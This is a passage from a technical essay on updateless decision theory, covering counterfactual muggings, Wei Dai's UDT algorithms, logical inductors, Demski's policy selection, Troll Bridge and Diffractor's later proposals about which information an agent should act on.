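| Neither | $225 | $500 | Refuses |
| The being only | $450 | $0 | Pays |
| The coin only | −$50 | $500 | Refuses |
| Both | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |

The fully updateless agent refuses to pay because it still gives weight to No-mega. The fully updateful agent also refuses, because it no longer gives weight to Tails. Only the agent that updates on which being it has met, but not on the coin, pays. This third option is quite attractive because the agent has learned whom it is dealing with and can still expect Omega's prize if the coin lands Tails.

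Soto arranges such positions in a lattice, which is a kind of partial ordering. With three facts there are eight positions, one for each set of facts the agent might refuse to update on. One position is more updateless than another if its set contains every fact in the other's set and at least one more. In many pairs, such as "the being only" and "the coin only" above, neither position is more updateless than the other.

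A reader pointed out, and Soto agreed, that an agent could also take finer positions, such as committing to update with some fixed probability, or only if at least three of five facts turn out to be true. It could also average the two standards. Suppose that after seeing Heads in the original mugging, the agent gives weight w to the prior value of paying and 1 − w to the posterior value. Paying is then worth 450w − 100(1 − w) dollars and refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays if w is above 2/11, or about 18%.

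These positions move the choice to which updating rule the agent should adopt. An agent with the even prior over Omega and No-mega has no reason to adopt a rule of updating on which being it has met but not on the coin. The rule leads it to pay Omega, which by that prior is worth $225, while refusing is worth $500. Once the agent has updated on both facts, it still has no reason to adopt the rule, since paying then costs $100. The rule looks best only by the probabilities of an agent that is certain of Omega and undecided about the coin, and whether to use those probabilities was the original question.

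The same is true of the weight w. An agent that sets w using its prior will want it above 2/11, and one that sets it after seeing Heads will want it below 2/11. If the agent uses a further rule to set w, it will also need a standard for choosing that rule.

Stopping a calculation early gives another kind of intermediate state. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent uses an inductor that has run only briefly to choose a policy, which specifies how to use what a longer run finds. This handles several problems that seem to require updateless reasoning, although according to the post it probably won't give the insight that a real solution would. Someone still has to decide how long the first run should be.

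Soto reports a similar outcome from his work with Abram Demski on logical inductors. Their framework left what an agent updates on as a free parameter. One reader suggested having the agent update on every calculation and no observations, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that the distinction between calculations and observations may not be sharp. He also doubted that all other agents would pass up the apparent gains from ignoring certain calculations.

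To cover these cases, the third premise should say that the agent's standard uses some state of belief, which may be the prior, the posterior or something in between. The argument then supports the slightly weaker conclusion that an agent that has learned everything still has to decide which state of belief to rank its options by, and can't get the answer from the information.

### How much the argument proves

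Part of the conclusion follows from the definitions. Let V(π) be the expected value of a procedure π by the prior, and V(π | i) its expected value after the agent has learned i. The updateless agent's policy maximises V(π), so no procedure can score higher by the prior. The updateful agent's act maximises V(π | i), so no procedure can score higher by the posterior, provided that both calculations treat causation in the same way. A learn-then-select procedure can equal either agent by that agent's own standard, but it can't equal both where the standards favour different acts. For example, no agent can both pay and refuse when the coin lands Heads.

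This argument doesn't rule out that an intermediate standard is right, and it doesn't show how often the standards conflict. They never conflict in the button game. Soto has said elsewhere that getting the full benefits of both approaches is impossible by definition, which is fair whenever they conflict.

His 2024 post gives reasons to think such conflicts are a basic feature of combining learning with game theory, but no impossibility proof. He counts the failure of past attempts as only slight evidence. He also mentions unpublished work by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. Those results assume that the agent's environment doesn't contain too much information that is harmful to learn.

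*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a later formal paper, studies the related question of under what conditions agents keep their properties over time, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Whether an updateless agent would choose to stay updateless is a separate question from whether it should have used its prior in the first place.

Soto accepts that some agents can get both benefits. Suppose an agent might face a mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and is sure that the digit's only other use is to answer a question on a television quiz. It can plan to compute the digit, answer the question, and then forget the digit. If it instead knows exactly which offer rewards it for ignoring the digit, it can plan to accept that offer and use the digit everywhere else. The agent can choose either plan by its prior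 and loses nothing by doing so. Most agents can't plan like this, because they don't know which situations they will face or which information will turn out to help.

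## The updateless answer: learn everything and follow the policy the prior prefers

An updateless agent could remember the digit after the quiz and still respond to Omega in the way that is best according to its prior. Wei Dai published an algorithm for such an agent in 2009 and corrected it in 2010.

### The algorithm of 2009

*Towards a New Decision Theory* treats an agent as a decision algorithm, S, that can read its own source code. S takes an input, X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output, Y, which is the agent's action. The world is another program, which runs S whenever the agent makes a decision. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it considers a list of candidates.

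For each possible Y, S works out how these programs would run if it returned Y on input X. McAllister writes the expected utility of Y as

EU_X(Y) = Σ over E of M(X, Y, E) U(E).

Here E is a complete history of how all the programs run, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is its probability if S were to return Y on X. S returns the output with the highest total. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition". He had no account of how it should work, because that requires a theory for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out.

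S uses X to find out which parts of the world depend on its output, but unlike an updateful agent, it doesn't use X to rule out any worlds. In Dai's version of the counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and takes $100 from the agent if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's predictor to find out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". S's output on "heads" therefore affects the payoff whichever way the coin lands. If the predictor is reliable, S pays, because paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

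This works even if the predictor doesn't contain a copy of S, because Dai also counts what he calls logical consequences. If another program always gives the same output as S, then S can infer that program's output from its own choice.

In most situations, an act only matters in worlds where the agent has actually received X, and the algorithm then agrees with an updateful agent. Let p(w) be the prior probability of world w, and u(w, Y) the agent's payoff there if it returns Y on input X. The value of Y by the prior is

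Σ over worlds with X of p(w) u(w, Y) + a constant,

where the constant comes from all the worlds in which the agent doesn't receive X. An updateful agent would drop the constant and divide the rest by the prior probability of X. Neither step changes which Y comes out best. In Dai's urn, for example, an agent that has seen one red ball will state a probability of 4/9 for the next, although it has never set the probability of a white first ball to zero. Its answer after a red ball simply makes no difference to its score in the worlds where the first ball was white.

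### Two copies that must give different answers

The 2009 algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed this would also produce the best overall policy, but he then found a case where it apparently didn't. He explained his assumption in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) and later quoted that passage in the comments on Diffractor's *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024).

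Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and has to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. The agent wants to maximize the total.

Both copies run S, but on different inputs. When copy 1 considers A, it needs to know what copy 2 would do if S returned A on input 1. If it expects copy 2 to match its letter, A and B are both worth nothing. If it expects copy 2 to choose the other letter, both are worth $20. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either letter regardless of its own choice, both are worth $10. In none of these cases does copy 1 have a reason to prefer A or B, and the same is true of copy 2. If S breaks ties by taking the first letter of the alphabet, both copies choose A and get nothing.

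The 2010 version, UDT 1.1, ranks complete policies instead.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | A | A | $0 |
| A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2 | A | B | $20 |
| B if numbered 1, A if numbered 2 | B | A | $20 |
| Always choose B | B | B | $0 |

There is still a tie, but now it is between two policies that both work. The copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy. Each then looks up what that policy assigns to its own number. In McAllister's notation, M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E), the probability of a history if the algorithm implemented the complete mapping f.

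One reader defended the original algorithm by noting that it could succeed with a suitable M. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 has a clear reason to choose A and copy 2 has a clear reason to choose B. But whoever supplied M would already have had to decide which copy should choose which letter.

A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* had described something close to the 2010 version a few months earlier. Suppose the agent's creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every input the agent might receive. When the agent receives X, it works out what the creator would have written next to X, and does that. An agent like this can learn as much as it likes, since what it learns only helps it identify which entry to follow.

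### Why an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant

Yudkowsky's claim that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant relies on this picture of learning. Reacting as its past self would have wanted may not be best for the branch of events the agent ends up in, but Yudkowsky answers that an updateless agent never accepted "do what is best for this branch" as the standard of rational choice. Seeing Heads therefore doesn't tempt it to abandon its plan, so it can look at the coin without losing the cooperation of the self that would have seen Tails.

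Soto sometimes wrote as though updateless agents were scared of information, which he conceded might have been an unfair caricature. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think about each one beforehand.

Another reader suggested that an agent could treat its reluctance to learn something true as a warning. If it calculates that a piece of information would make it worse off, it must be predicting that it would handle that information badly in some case, and it could correct its policy for that case. At worst, it could act as it would have without the information. Soto thought that only complete updatelessness could make an agent safe in this way whatever its prior, and he considers it a bad idea for other reasons.

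### A proof that information can't hurt an agent that chooses policies

The reader's last remark is the main step in a short proof. Suppose an agent can get either a rough signal, r, or a finer signal, s, from which it could work out r. For example, r might be the colour of a playing card and s its suit. Getting no information is the case where r is always the same.

Take any policy π for the rough signal, which prescribes the act π(r). An agent with the finer signal can work out r from s and then do the same thing. Its policy is

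π′(s) = π(r(s)).

This policy ignores the extra detail in s, so it leads to the same act as π in every world. Now assume that the payoff in each world depends only on that world and on what the agent would do in each of the worlds it might be in. Then π′ and π have the same payoff everywhere, and therefore the same expected value V by the prior. This is true of every π, including the best one, so

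max V over policies for s ≥ max V over policies for r.

The finer signal is strictly better if some policy that uses the extra detail has a higher value than every policy that ignores it.

Good's theorem also relies on the agent being able to do what it would have done anyway, but it assumes that the payoff in a world depends only on what the agent does in that world. The proof above allows the payoff to depend on what the agent would do in other worlds too, so it covers Omega, whose payment on Tails depends on what the agent would do on Heads.

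The agent has to follow the old policy, not just be able to. An updateful agent that has seen Heads could pay but won't, so before looking it would have given up to $450 to keep the coin covered. An updateless agent ranks policies by V both before and after it looks, so it would give nothing. Ann worries that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't give her the same guarantee if she might not stick to it.

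### When learning itself changes the payoffs

The proof fails if someone rewards or punishes the agent for having learned something, regardless of what it does with the information. The agent can still act as it would have acted in ignorance, but it no longer gets the same payoff for doing so. In the earlier example, a bystander pays $B for naming the side of Omega's coin that is up. An updateless agent expects 450 + B/2 dollars if it doesn't look and 450 + B dollars if it does. If an inspector imposes a fine of $F on anyone who has looked, the agent expects only 450 + B − F dollars from looking, so it should refuse to look if F is more than B/2. With a $100 prize for naming the side, any fine above $50 is enough.

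Yudkowsky allowed for this sort of case, but he thought that only a "perverse" agent would punish another just for having learned something, and that the punishing agent would lose by doing so. This seems too strong to me. An employer might dismiss anyone who opens a confidential file, whatever they intended to do with it, because a simple rule is easier to enforce. The employer could well gain from the rule, and its staff would have a good reason not to open the file even if they would never misuse it.

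Waiting to decide until after learning can also leave an agent worse off when someone else needs to see the decision early. Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024) discusses the assumption that an act is worth no more if the agent commits to it now than the agent expects it to be worth if its later self decides. The assumption fails against an opponent that can see present commitments but isn't clever enough to respond to what the agent will do later.

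For example, suppose a rival will drop a $100 claim against the agent only if it sees a signed refusal to negotiate today. The agent will receive a report tomorrow, and reading it before deciding would be worth $30. If the agent waits for the report, it gains $30 but loses $100, even if it would have refused to negotiate whatever the report said, because the rival can't work that out and responds only to the signature. The agent could avoid most of the loss by signing today and reading the report tomorrow, so the harm comes from deciding late rather than from the report. But the proposed learn-then-select procedure delays the decision until the agent has learned everything, so it would miss the rival's deadline.

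Diffractor also notes that the assumption fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong, which is Ann's problem again.

### A digit with two uses

The television quiz that Soto mentions shows how much an agent can gain by using a fact in one place and not in another. The parity of a distant digit of pi replaces Omega's coin. The agent hasn't computed the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely. Omega can show that it hasn't picked a convenient digit by asking the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then using the digit at that position.

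If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $1,000 if the agent would have paid on odd. The agent will also appear on a quiz show, where the host pays $200 for the correct parity and nothing for a wrong answer. No one else's behavior depends on the digit, and Omega treats the agent the same whether or not it has computed the digit.

An agent that doesn't use the digit in the quiz has to guess, and the table assumes that it guesses "odd".

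| Where the agent uses the digit | Payoff if odd | Payoff if even | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| In neither | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Only in the mugging | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| Only in the quiz | $100 | $1,200 | $650 |

Always using the digit wins the quiz but gives up Omega's prize. Never using it earns an average of $450 from Omega and $100 from guessing. The best policy is to use the digit only in the quiz, which keeps the $450 and earns the full $200. An updateless agent can compute the digit at the start, give the host the right answer, and still pay Omega if the digit is odd. In that case it finishes with $100, although it knows that refusing to pay would have left it with $200.

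The advantage of treating the two situations differently depends on how often each comes up. Suppose the agent expects m muggings and k quizzes of this kind, each about a different digit. Always using the digits is worth 200k dollars, never using them 450m + 100k, and using them only in quizzes 450m + 200k. Using them only in quizzes therefore beats the better of the two blanket rules by the smaller of 450m and 100k. With one mugging and one quiz, the gain is $100. With one mugging and ten quizzes, the better blanket rule is to always use the digits, and the gain over it is $450.

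To get this gain, an agent has to know what kinds of situation its policy should distinguish. Most agents can't foresee this, as Soto noted, and they often don't know which facts they will be able to learn or how learning one might change their concepts. Such an agent may have to fall back on something like a blanket rule, and it has to choose the rule without reliable values for m and k.

An updateless agent doesn't need to have thought about the quiz beforehand. When the host asks the question, the agent can still work out which policy its prior favours, provided the prior included such quizzes as possibilities. If the prior left them out, or gave them a badly wrong probability, the calculation will have the same flaw however late the agent does it.

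### What a complete prior settles

An ideal agent has a prior that assigns a probability to every world it might be in, and it can calculate the best policy without effort. It can safely learn everything first if nobody rewards or punishes learning itself or needs to see a decision early. But its prior already determines which of that information it will act on. An agent that has to compute to find its policy is in a harder position, because it learns things along the way.

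Two such agents can therefore know the same facts and still disagree about which ones to act on. Suppose both have computed the digit in Omega's game and found it odd. The first agent's prior gave odd a probability of 50%, so it pays. The second agent's prior gave odd 95%. By that prior, a policy of paying is worth −$100 × 0.95 + $1,000 × 0.05 = −$45, so the second agent refuses. Paying is the better policy only for agents whose prior probability of odd was below 10/11, or about 91%.

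The proof holds for both agents because it guarantees only that information won't lower the best value an agent can achieve, as judged by its own prior. Soto made a related point in his answer to Yudkowsky, that there is no rule independent of an agent's beliefs for when an act should depend on a piece of information. Sharing more facts won't make these two agents agree. The second agent may find out that its 95% came from a mistake about the digits of pi. If its prior gave that mistake some probability, its policy can include paying when it discovers the error, as long as Omega also takes the discovery into account in its prediction. If its prior gave the mistake no probability, the agent had no reason to plan for discovering it.

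## When thinking is itself learning: choosing a policy from an early state of belief

An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, but a real agent has to compute which policy that is. In doing so, it learns mathematical facts it didn't know when it started, so by the time it has an answer, it no longer has the beliefs it wanted to use to judge the policies.

The search can also be far too large to finish. Suppose an agent sees one of two observations in each round and then chooses one of two acts. Over three rounds it can face 14 situations (2 + 4 + 8), so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies to compare. Over ten rounds there are 2,046 situations, and the number of policies has 616 digits. Diffractor's first *UDT1.01* post explains that no shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy one can describe an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes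 all others.

The agent could leave most of the work to its later selves, who will have computed more. Scott Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that this is harder when the later selves will learn mathematical facts than when they will make observations. An agent that will see a coin flip can write down one act for Heads and one for Tails, and its later self only has to look up the right entry. But the agent can't write down an act for every mathematical result its later selves might find. It has to choose a program for them to run, and that program will be more powerful than the agent and do things the agent doesn't understand.

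### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Suppose again that a distant digit of pi, here the trillionth, replaces Omega's coin, with odd as the losing side. An agent that hasn't computed the digit will naturally give each parity a probability of 1/2. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about something that already follows from what the agent knows.

Strictly speaking, probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A claim must be at least as probable as anything it follows from, so an agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out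 that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent that can do every relevant calculation. If the trillionth digit is odd, such an agent's prior already gives "odd" probability 1. Paying is then worth −$100, so the agent refuses even if it is fully updateless.

A bounded agent therefore needs a prior that is uncertain about the digit, and it must be able to return to that prior after computing the digit. An agent that has seen Heads can still describe a consistent world where the coin landed Tails, but an agent that has computed an odd digit would have to describe an impossible world where the same digit is even. This requires counterpossible reasoning, which is reasoning about what would follow from an impossibility. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that generally intelligent agents need a decision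 theory that can do this. They try to build one from graphical models and another from proof search.

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Diffractor describes how assuming one false digit can force changes to other mathematical facts. Suppose the digit is even and Omega wants to know what the agent would do if it were odd. Omega has to imagine the agent's calculation returning "odd". But the agent might be calculating the digit in several ways at once, using a well-known formula, an estimate from random samples, an encrypted program and a program that checks its own steps for errors. For all of these to return "odd", Omega has to change more and more related facts, until it has changed all of mathematics.

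Omega might instead change only the most obvious calculations, but then whether it rewards an agent depends on how that agent computes the digit. Suppose again that the digit is really even. Agent A computes it in an obscure way that Omega's changes miss. In Omega's imagined case, A still concludes that the digit is even, so agreeing to pay if it is odd seems to cost nothing, and A agrees. Agent B uses a standard method, which returns "odd" in the imagined case, so B refuses. Omega gives A $1,000 and B nothing, although they differ only in how they do arithmetic. Diffractor considers this problem unfair.

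A does better than an updateless agent. If the digit is odd, A finds this out and refuses to pay, losing nothing, and if it is even, A collects $1,000. If the prior treats odd and even as equally likely, this is worth $500, compared with $450 for always paying. But A gets the extra $50 only because of a gap in Omega's simulation, and an agent can't assume there will be one.

### Logical inductors

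An agent can use a logical inductor to give the digit a probability before computing it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the first such algorithm.

The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A theorem prover runs in the background and proves more statements each day. Traders are programs that read the prices and place bets. They must run in polynomial time, which means their daily running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

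A logical inductor can achieve this because it only has to withstand traders with limited computing power. The classic arguments for probability theory require a reasoner to set its prices so that no bookmaker, however powerful, can guarantee it a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker who has computed a digit that the reasoner hasn't can always guarantee it a loss. Only a reasoner that knew all of mathematics could therefore meet the classic standard.

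It also learns patterns in facts it can't yet compute. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit is even" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could buy a share each time, collect $1 about half the time, and make an average profit of 20 cents a share, with no limit on the total. If no trader can find a better way to predict the digits, the price must therefore approach 50 cents. Once the theorem prover has settled a digit, the price of the claim about it should move to $1 or zero. These guarantees concern the long run, and the price can be badly wrong on any particular early day.

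An agent that acts on the inductor's latest prices is updateful about mathematics. Once the price of "even" has fallen to zero, the agent refuses Omega. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this lack of "updatelessness for computations" as one of the two obstacles. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that could set aside its knowledge of which mathematical theory it was in, but not the results of its computations.

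### Choosing a policy partway through

Abram Demski proposed a way around the problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017). His agent chooses its policy using beliefs it held before it knew the digit, when both parities still seemed possible, so it doesn't have to imagine a false digit.

Suppose the agent faces a long series of separate decision problems, and has time to run its inductor for n steps in problem number n. Write P_n for the inductor's prices after n steps. The agent then does the following:

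1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n), and gets the prices P_f(n).
2. It takes a list of policies, Π_n. Each policy is a program that reads the later prices P_n and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, feeds P_n to the chosen policy, and does what the policy returns.

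In symbols, the agent chooses

π\* = argmax over π in Π_n of E_f(n)[U | the agent adopts π],

and its act is π\*(P_n). The later prices can affect the act but not the choice of policy.

The early inductor has to estimate how well a policy will do without knowing the prices the policy will read. It can do this because even a very late day can be named in a few symbols, as in "the price on day 1,000,000,000,000", so traders can bet on that price long before the day comes. Demski strengthens the inductor for this purpose by letting traders use exponential instead of polynomial time.

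He also has to keep the list of policies from growing too quickly. When the list is long and the inductor's estimates are rough, the policy with the highest estimate is probably overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can identify the policies near the top and profit by betting against them, which lowers their prices.

The agent also has to try other policies now and then, at moments the early inductor can't predict. Otherwise it could get stuck on a false belief. For example, if it were offered a choice between $5 and $10, it might believe that taking the $10 would somehow cost it $10, always take the $5, and never find out it was wrong.

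### The logical mugging and a predictor the agent can simulate

In the logical mugging, the digit-of-pi version of Omega's game, the agent uses the early price of "even" the way an ideal updateless agent uses its prior, so it chooses to pay if that price is above about 9 cents. The inductor then keeps running and finds that the digit is odd, but the agent follows its policy and pays anyway. According to Demski, the agent converges to paying whenever the digit is too hard to compute within f(n) steps.

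The chosen policy can still use the digit elsewhere. If the agent will also appear on the quiz show that pays $200 for the correct parity, the best policy by the early prices is to read the answer from P_n for the quiz and ignore it when Omega asks for money. This policy is worth $650, the same amount the ideal updateless agent expected.

Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed one. The predictor has time for g(n) steps of the inductor, far fewer than the agent's n, so the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in the closed box.

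This ability hurts an updateful agent. The agent knows whether the closed box is full, and either way it gains $1,000 by taking both. The predictor can't follow the agent's reasoning in detail, but over a series of these problems it learns that the agent always takes both boxes, so it leaves the closed one empty and the agent gets $1,000 each time.

A policy-selecting agent can get the $1,000,000 if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), because the predictor then has time to repeat the calculation that chose the policy and respond to its result. In the early state, the agent expects $1,000,000 from taking only the closed box and $1,000 from taking both. It commits to taking only the closed box, and it still leaves the $1,000 behind when it later works out that the closed box is full.

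If the predictor is less strict, the agent may occasionally take the $1,000. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will leave the $1,000. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 with a probability just above 95%. If the predictor instead puts money in the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best to leave the $1,000 every time.

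### How early the first run should stop

These results depend on f(n). Suppose that for its first 100 steps, the inductor underrates the chance that a distant digit is even and prices it at 5 cents. After 100 steps it has learned that even and odd digits are equally common, and after 500 steps it has computed the digit Omega uses, which is odd.

| Length of the first run | Price of "even" | Value of paying | Policy chosen |
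|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 steps | 5 cents | −$45 | Refuse |
| 100 to 499 steps | 50 cents | $450 | Pay |
| 500 steps or more | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

The first run has to be long enough to give the agent good beliefs but short enough that it doesn't yet know the digit. If f(n) = √n and Omega keeps using this digit, the first run reaches 100 steps in problem 10,000 and 500 steps in problem 250,000. The agent pays Omega between those two problems and refuses before and after.

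A slower-growing f keeps the agent ignorant of the digit for longer, but it also delays the point at which the agent's policies make sense. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the first run doesn't reach 100 steps until problem 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly problem 10³⁰. If Omega had picked a digit that the inductor can compute in 50 steps, no f would make the agent pay, because it would learn the digit before its beliefs about digits became sensible. Demski calls this a real trade-off and writes that to pay Omega over digits that are easier to compute, "you have to accept crazier possibilities".

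The inductor may have some information from the first step. In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But the inductor may start with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's sense data, and from either it could infer at once that the agent exists. The agent would then know that it exists before choosing its policy, however short the inductor's first run.

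A reader asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide how to respond to each. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough for the agent to recognise a mugging or know how to respond.

He called the method "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight and no guidance for choosing f. He still thought it was worth knowing because it solved more problems at once than any other trick of its kind. He also thought there was probably no principled way to choose f, but that something formal could probably be said about the choice.

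Soto later argued in a comment that no general method can exist. A belief state is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, or contains harmful knowledge because it has taken in too much. An agent could avoid both only if it already knew which information to use, or happened to start with the right prior. Adding stages before f(n) would move the same choice to the earliest stage. I think this shows that f can't be right for every possible problem, but it leaves open whether some f would do well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Soto also thought this was the more promising question.

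### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on one of Demski's problems whatever f is. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses as one of its unpredictable experiments, but not if the agent crosses because it judges crossing best.

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only as an experiment. The bridge blows up every time it does, which seems to confirm the belief. Demski sketches an argument that an agent with a good prior will also end up refusing to cross, so the problem may not be limited to bad priors.

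The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem says that it can also prove S. Let S be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable, the inductor has found the proof, and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed either as an experiment or because it judged crossing best.
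3. It can't have judged crossing best, because an inductor that had found the proof would expect crossing to end in an explosion.
4. So it crossed as an experiment, and the troll blew up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove S itself. It stays off the bridge from then on, except when it experiments.

A shorter first run only postpones this failure. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the early inductor eventually finds the proof, so the failure is separate from the trade-off between learning too little and too much.

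Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and a reader doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski answered that in one version of logical induction, the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as the theorem prover proves it, so such a trader would immediately lose all its money. He thought other versions would probably behave the same way, but accepted that the proof might fail if prices adjusted more slowly.

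### Which facts to learn before choosing

An agent using f decides how long to compute before choosing a policy, regardless of which facts the computation reveals. Diffractor suggests in *Doubts about Updatelessness* that the agent should instead consider which facts it would learn. It can safely learn a fact before choosing a policy if Omega would hold that fact fixed when working out what the agent would have done.

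Suppose an agent may look at the first of two bits, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid on 0. An agent that always pays without looking expects 50 cents. If it looks and the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the first bit is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent does better to refuse. An agent that looks before choosing its policy therefore expects 62.5 cents.

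This works only if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines a different second bit. If Omega changes both, an agent that pays only when the first bit is 1 will refuse to pay in the imagined case and lose the $2. In that case, the agent should choose its policy before looking. Diffractor proves the general result in the same way as Good's theorem, with policies in place of acts.

For the trillionth digit of pi, however, the agent would have to know which other mathematical facts Omega holds fixed when it imagines a different digit, and mathematics doesn't determine this. The proof also relies on ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors.

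Soto and Demski worked on the problem in 2023 with Alex Appel (Diffractor). Soto's CV lists the result as a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. One of its requirements is that an agent should never need to commit itself in advance, because it would act the same way without the commitment. Demski's earlier agent may largely meet this requirement, but only by locking in a policy. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use.

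The free parameter of the 2023 framework is what the agent should update on, and choosing it is a more general version of choosing f. One reader of the technical report found the consequences of being updateless about logic so messy that updating on all of logic began to look attractive.

Diffractor later proposed a rule, explained in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, that is more flexible than a single f. Under this rule, the agent judges an act's ordinary consequences by its present beliefs. To judge how the act affects situations it might have been in instead, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that could still make a commitment and didn't yet know which way things would go. In the example with the 500-step digit, that self is the agent just before step 500, which knows far more than it did after 100 steps and would still choose to pay.

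The agent can't consult the self that would have found an even digit. In Diffractor's view, there is no objective fact about what an agent would believe if the digits of pi were different. The past self's wishes also aren't absolute. The ordinary consequences of an act can outweigh the promise if they turn out to matter much more than the past self expected.

The rule requires much less bookkeeping than a search through every policy. Diffractor first limits the environments to ones where the chance of each observation varies linearly with the agent's probabilities of acting. Even then, with two observations, two acts and ten rounds, the agent needs about two million numbers to track how its act in each situation affects every other situation. It needs about two thousand if it tracks only how each act affects its past selves' expected utility. The total still grows exponentially with the number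 of rounds, and Diffractor knew of no principled way to group similar situations.

Diffractor expects ordinary consequences to control most of the agent's choices if cases like Omega's are rare and the agent limits how much it will give up for them. Diffractor's earlier results needed a similar assumption, that not too much of the information is harmful to learn. This seems reasonable for an agent that mostly deals with things that don't predict it, but less so for one that constantly bargains with other sophisticated agents.

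Even under that assumption, the work is incomplete. Diffractor has not quite succeeded in turning updateless decision theory into an algorithm with proven guarantees, and is still unsure when an agent should defer to a past self that couldn't have planned for what the agent has since observed. Versions of the agent that have made different observations of this kind can disagree about what their actions affect, and may then work against each other.

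## Who selects the selection rule? Filters, added levels and the regress

In all the methods so far, the agent that acts also chooses the selection rule. A separate mechanism could choose it instead, so that the acting agent never has to handle harmful information.

### Flags and sandboxes

The reader who told Soto that ignoring information was easy suggested two ways to do it in software. The agent could attach a flag to a piece of information, meaning "ignore this in this situation". Or a separate program could do the agent's thinking in a sandbox, returning only true and useful conclusions and withholding anything harmful. Soto thought the two designs were equivalent and that his objection applied to both, because something still has to decide what to flag or withhold.

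Suppose an updateful agent uses a sandbox in the covered-coin version of the mugging. Before the agent answers Omega, the sandbox checks the coin and either reports the result or returns nothing.

Suppose the coin landed Heads and the sandbox ranks its options by the posterior. It reports Heads, because the agent then says no and loses nothing, whereas if it stayed silent the agent would say yes and lose $100. The agent therefore does no better than if it had looked for itself. A sandbox that ranks its options by the prior stays silent on Heads, because that policy is worth $450. Likewise, a program that works from the posterior would never flag Heads, since using Heads saves $100.

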